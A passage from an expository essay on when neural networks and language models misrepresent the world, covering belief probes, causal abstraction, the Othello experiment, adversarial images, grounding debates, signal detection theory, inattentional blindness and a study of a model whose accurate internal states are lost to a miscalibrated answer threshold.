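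- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions where they would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** the state treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and rewording a sentence does not change the result.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

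Herrmann and Levinstein regard the accuracy standard as a starting point. They compare it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one begins by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder ones, such as quantum computing. Researchers who select states for being true may never find a false belief, but once a method works on easy questions, they can apply it to harder ones and look for systematic mistakes.

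It is sensible to test a method on easy questions before using it on harder ones, but only if the method still measures the same thing on the harder questions. On easy questions, true answers also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. Where false beliefs are likely, an answer can have one of these properties without the others. If a probe has learned to detect what most people accept, it will respond to a popular misconception as it does to a truth. Researchers will then conclude that the model has a false belief, although the state may have accurately represented what most people think.

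Probes have failed in this way on much simpler material. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), Marks and Tegmark responded to this criticism by building new datasets and testing whether changing the state altered the model's answers. They also found that the pattern separating true from false statements could differ between closely related kinds of sentence, which is some evidence against uniformity.

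Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A state that was coherent, uniform and used, but wrong about some subject, would be good evidence of a false belief. Coherence alone is weak evidence, because a state that represents what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that represents what is true.

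Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, because any state that stores truth values could store the wrong one. Researchers can also cause such an error deliberately. In one of their illustrations, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false*. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the state. The researchers also know that the altered state is wrong because they made it wrong, which avoids the problem with labels.

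### Explaining a wrong answer by a wrong step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a more exact way to reason from interventions. Its main example is a task that psychologists use with children and apes. The subject sees two shapes and two faces, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results.

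*Causal abstraction* is a relation between an algorithm and a network. The network implements the algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's steps so that changing the activations always has the effect the algorithm predicts. A common way to change them is an *interchange intervention*, in which researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other.

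Now suppose a network gets nearly every case right but goes into its "same" state for one pair of faces that differ. The pair might be a smile and a smirk:

| Shapes | Faces | Network's state for the faces | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Smile, frown | Different | Yes | Yes |
| Different | Smile, smile | Same | No | No |
| Different | Smile, smirk | Same | No | Yes |
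| Different | Smile, smirk | Different (copied from the first row) | Yes | Yes |

In the third row the network answers incorrectly, possibly because of its state for the faces. In the last row, researchers test this by replacing that state with the one from the smile and frown, and the answer becomes correct. So the final comparison works, and the earlier state explains the failure. If the answer had stayed "no", either the comparison would have been at fault or the network would not have been using this state.

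### A game board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Yetman reports that its preferred next move was legal 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, its preferred move was still legal 99.98 per cent of the time. The network could hardly have done this by looking up games it had seen.

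Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Simple linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. More complex probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for a network with random weights. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes read the board very well if the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The earlier linear probes had done badly because the researchers had trained them to detect the wrong property, not because the network's states were wrong.

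The remaining 1.7 per cent is about one square per board, and the probe's score alone can't show whether the probe or the network was mistaken. The network's nearly perfect play doesn't rule out a mistake in the network, since one wrong square often doesn't affect whether a particular move is legal.

Interventions gave clearer evidence about whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe read one square differently, for example as white instead of black. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 if they had not changed. For boards that could never occur in a real game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

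In each of these runs, the network's state misrepresented the game in progress, and its choice of moves changed as expected given that error. This satisfies all of Harding's criteria. The runs show what an error would do, but not how often errors occur without interference. The same method could test for such naturally occurring errors. Researchers could take one of the rare illegal moves, find a square that the probe reads incorrectly, correct it in the activations, and see whether the network then chooses a legal move. If it does, and correcting other squares makes no difference, the network was probably wrong about that square.

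### When every network fits every algorithm

The example of the smile and the smirk raises the disjunction problem in a new form. The algorithm might check whether the faces are *the same, or a smile and a smirk*, rather than just whether they are the same. The network implements this disjunctive algorithm perfectly but only approximates the simpler one. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the network implements the disjunctive algorithm, under which it makes no error.

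Geiger and colleagues explain that a mapping between a network and an algorithm often has to combine the activations of many units. In an earlier study of a trained network, Geiger's group could not find the matching algorithm in any set of individual units, but found it after rotating the space of activations, which is a simple linear operation. But Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm that computes the right answers and is small enough to fit in it. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models could not do.

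If any algorithm can count as a description of a network, a researcher can describe the same network as making an error or as making none. One remedy, common in current research, is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues think this may be too strict, since small recurrent networks can store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear mapping captures. Nonlinear mappings can also be hard to find. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even a flexible learning method failed to find mappings that the theorem guarantees exist.

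Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that implementing an algorithm is not enough to explain behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody used to find the mapping. If the network has a general state for *same*, it should cope with arrows pointing up and down as well as with faces. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to predict whether a model would answer correctly on new versions of a task. One new version involved judging whether a price in Turkish lira falls between two numbers.

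This gives a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm and count the smirk as an error, since the version with the exception describes one pair of faces better but predicts nothing else. Researchers should also settle the mapping on cases that the network gets right before they use it to diagnose a failure, because someone who can adjust the mapping afterwards can make the error appear at almost any step. But if a network fails in many related cases, a more complicated content may predict its behaviour better than a simple one, and then it is less clear that the failures are errors.

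### The panda and the gibbon

Adversarial images are one such case. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They calculated how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increased it. People could see no difference, but the network now labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

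In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged the seemingly obvious conclusion that the network misrepresented a panda as a gibbon. They took small photographs in ten categories, altered each one slightly so that a trained network would put it in a randomly chosen category, and labelled it with that category. To a person, the pictures looked ordinary but mostly had wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing and 95.3 per cent after ordinary training.

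The new network could not have learned what cats look like from the visible animals, because their labels were random. It must have learned from the faint patterns the researchers had added, which must also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks rely on patterns that predict the category but that people do not notice.

Later work has limited this conclusion. In a comment published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled a network without containing any such useful pattern, so at least some of these failures are simply defects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained without labels, so they may depend more on the training method than on what cats look like. People also seem to be somewhat sensitive to the patterns. When Veerabadran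 and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

Where the patterns are real, Harding's criteria give different results for different states in the same network. Suppose an early state responds to a faint texture common in photographs of gibbons. It carries information about the texture, and later layers use it. If its content is *gibbon-like texture*, it is accurate about the altered panda, because the researchers put that texture there. Training adjusted the network so that its final state, which produces the label, would match the labels people had given to photographs. Those people labelled animals, not textures, so by that standard the final state is wrong about the panda.

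The same choice arose with the magnetic bacteria, whose internal state could be described as right about the field or wrong about the oxygen. Researchers can intervene on the network to find out which of its states led to the answer "gibbon". For example, they could restore the early state to its value for the original photograph and see whether the answer changes back to "panda". If it does, they have found the cause of the wrong answer, but the early state may still have been accurate about the texture.

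## Whether language models misrepresent the world or only text

With the altered panda, one state could be wrong about the animal while another was right about the texture. Language models raise the same question about what a state represents, but on a larger scale, because nearly everything they learn reaches them as text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", which is now false but is still how most people would finish the sentence. At least one of the model's internal states has become wrong if those states represent Poland, but they are still right if they represent what people are likely to write.

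A model's sentences are easier to judge than its internal states, since a false English sentence is false whoever wrote it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review several philosophers who think that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, much as someone can refer to a stranger after hearing the name from others. Such a sentence would then be false even if no internal state misrepresented anything. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes the more radical view that when a model calls a statement true, it only expresses a commitment within the conversation and does not claim that the statement matches the facts. On this view, models do not represent the world, and one would expect them to invent facts.

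### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same difficulty for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They think the states of a network trained on text can be about dogs or rainstorms, apart from any meaning that readers give those states, but they do not claim that such a network would understand anything.

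The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument for the opposite view. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other speaker invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot connect the word to anything.

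Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks' activations came to track how probable each hidden state of the process was. This is good evidence that predicting a sequence can produce states that track its unseen source. But the source in that experiment only generated sequences, whereas much of what catapults do is never written down.

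The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must have a suitable causal or informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying information about it.

The case for the first condition is that text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. People, too, learn about quarks and ancient cities only through long chains of books and instruments. Williams sees a difficulty, because people constantly write about absent, past and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a problem for theories that require a word to signal the presence of the thing it names, but it matters less for general facts, since what geography books give as the capital of France depends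 on which city is the capital.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the second, teleosemantic condition. Training retains weights that reduce the loss, much as evolution retains traits that raise fitness. Training changes weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random, but they think this makes no difference to whether the result has a function. They also argue that models meet the main conditions of several other theories, because the models' states carry information, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning and match the structure of things like colours. But even if training selects states, we still need to know what it selects them for to settle the case of Warsaw.

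### What each stage of training rewards

In the first stage, called *pretraining*, the model learns only to predict the next word. Williams points out that if the most likely continuation is false, its falsity makes no difference to this training. He concludes that the task of a model with no further training is to produce likely text. By that standard, the answer "Warsaw" is still correct after the capital has moved, as long as it remains the likely continuation.

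A model trained only to predict text may still have internal states that are about the world. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a system's training on word prediction that it does nothing but predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein note that tracking what is true often helps predict what people will write. In Williams's example, a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might first retrieve a country's real capital and then adjust its output away from that answer. The state for the real capital could be wrong about the world even though the model's task was only to predict text.

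In a 2026 essay on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say, more tentatively, that pretraining may be enough in some formal domains. Their example is a model trained on board game moves, like the one trained on Othello. The rules and the position determine which moves are legal, so training a model to predict legal moves strongly favors tracking the board. The facts about capital cities constrain what people write about them much less.

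Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common version of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for the chatbot. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which training raises the probability of outputs that people have labelled as true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, either way, states that help to produce accurate answers persist because they carry information about how things are. Williams agrees that fine-tuning changes the model's task, because raters can reject an answer for being false. A false answer such as "Warsaw" would therefore be a failure for a chatbot trained this way.

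The people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. It adds that a system may be able to understand things without states directed at the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that a language model gets its connection to the world from its raters, whereas animals evolved under pressure to find food and escape danger.

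The objection gains force from Williams's own reasoning about pretraining. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers:

| | Raters accept | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 900 | 40 |
| False answers | 30 | 30 |

For 930 of the answers, the raters accept what is true and reject what is false. For the other 70, they accept a false answer or reject a true one, and the reward always follows their judgment. If pretraining is insensitive to truth because it does not penalize falsehoods that are likely to appear in text, then this training is also insensitive to truth, because it does not penalize falsehoods that the raters believe.

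One could answer that the raters' beliefs merely connect the model to the facts, as the magnetic field connected the bacteria to oxygen-free water. A state that tracks the facts will also satisfy new, well-informed raters, while a state that tracks one group's opinions may not. This answer is most convincing when raters look things up. When they rely on memory, their opinions explain the rewards better than the facts do, and it is hard to see why a state shaped by those rewards should count as wrong whenever it repeats the raters' mistake.

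### When the text is the same either way

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of which differences in the world are useful for a text predictor to represent. He calls two states of the world *linguistically equivalent* if no amount of text could distinguish them, meaning that every possible stretch of text has the same next-word probabilities in both.

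Imagine a large number of countries. In half of them the government is in the old capital, and in the other half it has moved elsewhere. A model has to complete the sentence "The capital is" for each country. It can either keep the two kinds of country apart and make a separate prediction for each, or merge them and use the average. The table gives the extra loss from merging, assuming that the only possible answers are the old city and the new one:

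| | Texts naming the old city if the government stayed | Texts naming the old city if it moved | Merged prediction | Extra loss from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move is secret | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| There are rumours | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.01 |
| The press reports it | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.37 |

In the last row, for example, a model that separates the two kinds of country has an average loss of 0.33, because some uncertainty about the next word remains. A model that merges them predicts each city with probability 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69, which is 0.37 higher.

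Dalla Riva proves in general that the extra loss is zero if and only if the merged states lead to the same predictions in the contexts that occur in training. If the move is secret, a model can therefore predict text as well as possible and still name the wrong city for half the countries. The model is in the same state whether or not the government has moved. The disjunction problem arises again here, because training on text alone gives no reason to interpret this state as *the government stayed*, which is sometimes false, rather than *the government stayed or moved secretly*.

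Weak differences may be lost too. Dalla Riva considers what happens if each distinction also carries a penalty for complexity. In the example, the penalty is 0.69 times a weight on simplicity. If the weight is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07, so separating the two kinds of country is worthwhile when the press reports the move but not when there are only rumours. He does not claim that real training imposes exactly this penalty.

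The theorem determines which states of the world a good predictor must distinguish, but not what its internal states represent. A model that distinguishes the countries in the last row might represent where each country's government is located, or only which city's name usually comes next, and its loss would be the same either way.

### Three kinds of false answer

The positions differ most clearly on particular errors. A chatbot might confidently answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, although most texts that mention the capital correctly name Canberra. It might repeat a misconception that appears more often in its training text than the correction does. Or it might cite a scientific paper that does not exist.

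| False answer | If states represent likely text | If states represent human beliefs | If states represent the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney as the capital | Error | Error, if the raters know the capital | Error |
| Common misconception | Accurate | Accurate, if the raters share it | Error |
| Invented citation | Possibly accurate | Error, if a state represents the paper as one that people accept | Error, if a state represents the paper as real |

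*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* supports the first column for pretrained models and the second for fine-tuned ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument supports the third column for models fine-tuned for accuracy. Williams would judge a pretrained model's answers by the first column and a fine-tuned model's by the third, but he leaves open what either model's internal states represent. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the claim that models have internal states that represent the world, but they don't tie it to one stage of training. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* doesn't fit any of the columns.

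Naming Sydney as Australia's capital is a poor test because it can count as an error in all three columns. An accurate state might still cause the error. Williams thinks "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". A state that represented this association would be correct, and the mistake would be using it to name a capital.

The invented citation is harder to classify. Suppose a model cannot recall a suitable paper and spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 plausible titles, giving each 0.001. The title it prints will almost certainly be invented, yet these probabilities may be the best it can assign with the information it has. The model need not have any internal state that represents one of the 1,000 papers as real. The citation may therefore mislead a reader without any internal misrepresentation on any of the three views.

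The misconception separates the views best, because only a state about the world has to be wrong in that case. But the columns may not cover every possibility. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states could have "alien" contents, which track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. Whether such a state is wrong could have no simple relation to whether the sentence is false.

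### Evidence that could separate the views

Many studies have found that the layout of a model's activations matches something in the world. Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models have similar activations for the names of similar colours, and Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations for place names in Llama-2 form a rough map. Williams warns that such a match could be a side effect of learning patterns in text. If people write about similar colours in similar ways, a model that captured only those patterns would match the colours too.

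Like Shea, Williams therefore looks for evidence that a model uses the match. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answers questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to its activations, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the question was about China produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Where it worked, it showed that later processing responds to a relation between activations, but not whether this relation stands for the one between countries and their capitals or for a pattern among words.

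Williams proposes a way to test whether a layer of a language model is for representing countries' capitals or only word associations. The test uses countries for which the two differ, such as Australia and Nigeria, where Lagos is probably mentioned more often than the capital. Researchers would adjust the layer's activations to match the true capitals more closely, and separately to match the word associations more closely. Whichever change improved performance more would indicate what the layer is for. The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. For a pretrained model, it is the probability given to the words that people write, and for a model trained on ratings, it is how often the answers are true.

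Chen and colleagues have run part of this test. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two pretrained models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers for truth, although these models had learned only to predict text, and that they did not try pushing the activations towards word associations instead. The result is good evidence that the models use the states the probes read, but it does not establish that those states represent places.

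Some failures suggest that language models represent text rather than the world. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles a statement of the form "A is B" fails with "B is A". Both statements describe the same fact in different strings of words, so the failure is easier to explain if the model stored a pattern in the text than if it stored the fact. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models still have representations in such cases, but that these are very complex and depend heavily on context.

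### Images, tools and checked answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and that having one is not enough. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels if its training rewarded nothing more. Attaching a language model to a robot, so that it translates instructions into commands, does not change what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a stronger case for representation of the world in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training preserves some of these systems' states because they help choose actions that have the intended result.

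According to Dalla Riva, adding a new kind of task to the training can separate states of the world that the original text did not distinguish, and it cannot merge any that were already separate. He tested this on very small models trained to predict computer code. A model trained on code without brackets could not distinguish correctly bracketed code from code with its brackets shuffled. When a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, the model gave the correct version a clearly higher probability, though the training included no labels for correctness.

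Changing the wording of a prompt can't make a trained model distinguish two situations if it responds identically to the evidence about both. A search tool can help because it supplies different evidence. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that looked up the capital could answer "Kraków" without any further training. Even then, the model's state might represent the capital or only what the page says. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it is unclear whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model or to the whole loop of model, memory and tools.

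Developers also reward some answers only after a program has checked them, for instance by running code the model wrote. No person rates these answers, so the model can't earn a reward by repeating a false belief that raters share. Checked answers are therefore a better basis than ratings for states that can be wrong about something other than text or opinion. But if the tests leave out a case, code that fails in that case still earns the reward, and the internal state that produced it might mean *passes the tests* rather than *works*.

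## How accurate internal states lead to wrong answers

A system can give a wrong answer even when its internal state is accurate. The *readout*, the step that turns the state into an answer or an action, can lose or distort accurate information in the state. For example, the person in prism glasses reached the wrong way despite having good information about where the object was. Readouts are easiest to study when there are only two possible answers, because a theory from the 1950s separates the quality of the evidence from the decision about which answer to give.

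### Good evidence and an extreme threshold

*Signal detection theory* treats a yes-or-no decision as a comparison between a score and a threshold, with "yes" as the answer if the score is higher. The score is the evidence available on one occasion, and it varies because of noise. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the scores are, on average, when there is something to detect and when there is not. Moving the threshold changes how often the answer is "yes" but not sensitivity.

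Researchers estimate sensitivity, or d′, from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of "yes" answers when the thing is there, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share when it is not:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. A d′ of 0 means guessing. A second formula measures bias:

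c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means a leaning towards "no", and a negative one a leaning towards "yes".

The vervet monkeys' two leopard calls differ almost entirely in threshold. The original call had a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2.56. The stricter call, at 60 and 1 per cent, has a d′ of 2.58. Monkeys could therefore give either call on nearly the same evidence. The original call has a bias (c) of zero, and the stricter call has a bias of about 1.

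Suppose a monkey's score averages 0 when there is no leopard and 2.58 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and that leopards are nearby half the time:

| Threshold | Calls when a leopard is near | Calls when none is near | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2.33 | 60% | 1% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0% | 50% |

The scores are the same in every row, and their AUC is 0.97. With a threshold of −3, the monkey calls almost every time, so another monkey learns almost nothing from the call. A scientist who recorded only the calls might conclude that the monkey can't detect leopards, but one who could read the scores could still use them to find leopards just as easily. When no leopard is near, a low score is accurate evidence, and the threshold causes the false call.

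### People who deny noticing what they can describe

People may also answer "no" because their threshold for saying "yes" is high. In *inattentional blindness*, people busy with one task fail to report something else in plain view. In a 1999 experiment, about half of those counting basketball passes did not report a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Researchers usually conclude that they did not see her, but the main evidence is often their answer to a question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" People might say "no" because they are unsure, or because "yes" would suggest that they had neglected the task.

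Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. Each person had only one critical trial, because after it they would expect a surprise. In three experiments, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the critical trial a coloured line appeared at the same time. In the other two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle, and an extra shape crossed the display for five seconds. Everyone then said whether they had noticed anything new and guessed at least one feature of the extra object.

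| Extra object | People who denied noticing it | Their sensitivity (d′) to its features | Bias of all participants (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | 107 of 374 | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
| Red or blue line | 234 of 844 | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Red line, with confidence ratings | 1,634 of 5,296 | Side 0.34 (the 204 most confident deniers) | Not measured |
| Black or white shape | 560 of 977 | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21 | 0.85 |
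| Orange or green shape | 2,339 of 8,069 | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23 | 0.45 |

All the sensitivities in the table were significantly above zero. In the first experiment, for example, 64 per cent of the people who denied noticing the line (68 of 107) chose the correct side. In the last two experiments, people who denied noticing the shape were not reliably better than chance at saying which side it was on.

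To measure bias, the researchers also asked people whose display contained nothing extra whether they had noticed anything. In the last experiment, 7.2 per cent of them said they had, compared with 71 per cent of those shown a shape. These rates give a d′ of 2.01 and a bias towards "no". With an unbiased threshold, the same d′ would have produced about 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, so this bias explains some, but not most, of the denials by people shown a shape.

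The effects among people who denied noticing were often small. A d′ of 0.12 for colour corresponds to about 52 per cent correct guesses. The much larger figure for black and white shapes is probably inflated, because people counting black squares rarely noticed a white shape and could have guessed that a shape they had missed was white. The figures also describe groups, because each person contributed one trial and Nartker and colleagues analysed the answers as if they came from a single observer.

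The journal published the paper with two reviewers' objections and replies from Nartker and colleagues. One reviewer reasoned that if the 39 wrong answers in the first experiment were guesses, about 39 of the right ones were lucky guesses too. That leaves 29 right answers from people who had detected something, which lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. By this method, the usual question overestimates blindness by at most about eight percentage points. Nartker and colleagues replied that the reviewer had assumed each person saw the line either completely or not at all, but the same result could arise if many people had weak evidence.

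The reviewer also doubted the result for the 204 people who were most confident that they had noticed nothing. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and the reviewer suspected that these 18 had misread the scale. The researchers replied that a person can be sure there was nothing and still be sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. Excluding the 18 would weaken the result, because 14 of them chose the correct side. The published sensitivity implies that about 121 of the 204 were correct. Without the 18, about 107 of 186 were correct, or 58 per cent, which is only slightly more than chance could easily produce.

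Another objection was that the experiments had no trial in which people could give the extra object their full attention, which would have confirmed that it was easy to see. The researchers replied that a bright shape shown for five seconds hardly needs this check. The second reviewer pointed out that many earlier studies had asked several follow-up questions, not just one. The researchers replied that most of those questions were also yes-or-no, and that people may be reluctant to take back an earlier "no".

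### Blindsight

The second reviewer also asked whether the correct guesses might come from unconscious processing. There is a similar dispute about *blindsight*, which Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described in 1974. Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they can locate or identify things there better than chance. The usual interpretation is that they process the information unconsciously, but the philosopher Ian Phillips, one of Nartker's co-authors, argues that they have weak conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it.

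These interpretations differ on where the error is. "I see nothing" is a true report of the person's experience if the vision is unconscious, and a false one if the vision is weak but conscious. Sensitivity alone cannot settle this, because d′ measures how well answers distinguish the cases, whether or not the person experiences anything. Nartker and colleagues hold that a deliberate judgement about an object's colour or shape is evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They call this conclusion tentative, and their evidence for the sensitivity itself is much stronger.

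### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In neural networks, researchers can look for the information without asking the system to guess. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

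The researchers then found the missing distinction in two places. The first was the model's 18th layer, where a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. The second was the scores from which the model chooses its next word. The difference between the scores for YES and NO, called the *margin*, had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe or additional training.

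The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 trials, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model always answered YES. As in the first row of the leopard table, the evidence is good, but the threshold is too low for the model to use it.

Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Villuri and colleagues estimated the new threshold for each of the 30 logical structures from the other 29. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

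Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81 per cent, mostly for the same reason. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the ranking of trials by margin stayed largely the same. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90 per cent, so fixing some of the remaining errors probably required more computation rather than a better threshold.

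The same pattern appeared across five models and 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options. Accuracy fell steadily as the margin's average moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's ability to rank conclusions changed much less. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed in a simpler way, giving a response that contained neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 trials.

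### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the margin with a probe helps to explain why a model's answers carry no information. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| Situation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the internal states |
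| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, as far as the probe can tell |

The logic test mainly showed miscalibration. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, so a little information was also concealed, but the difference was only 0.008 in Qwen3-8B.

In another test, an ant moved around a grid, and the small model had to judge a statement about where the ant ended up. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so little information about the correct answer could be recovered from either. For two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, the closest result to concealment in the study.

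A different failure occurred when the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. For one order of the options, the margin's AUC in Qwen3-4B fell to 0.03, so the model was separating the conclusions almost perfectly but attaching the wrong letter to each. Swapping the letters would correct this, but moving the threshold would not.

The model's states carried some information about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and not just whether it was plausible. Plausibility mattered because the probe could have scored well if invalid conclusions simply sounded odd. When the researchers removed the premises, the probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, so much of its success came from the conclusion alone. A classifier based on the words that premises and conclusions shared reached 0.76, well below the probe's score with the premises. The best evidence comes from conclusions in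 which two things had swapped roles but the wording was otherwise the same. On these, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. In the grid test, every false position was the true end of some other path, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.50.

### Earlier claims of hidden knowledge

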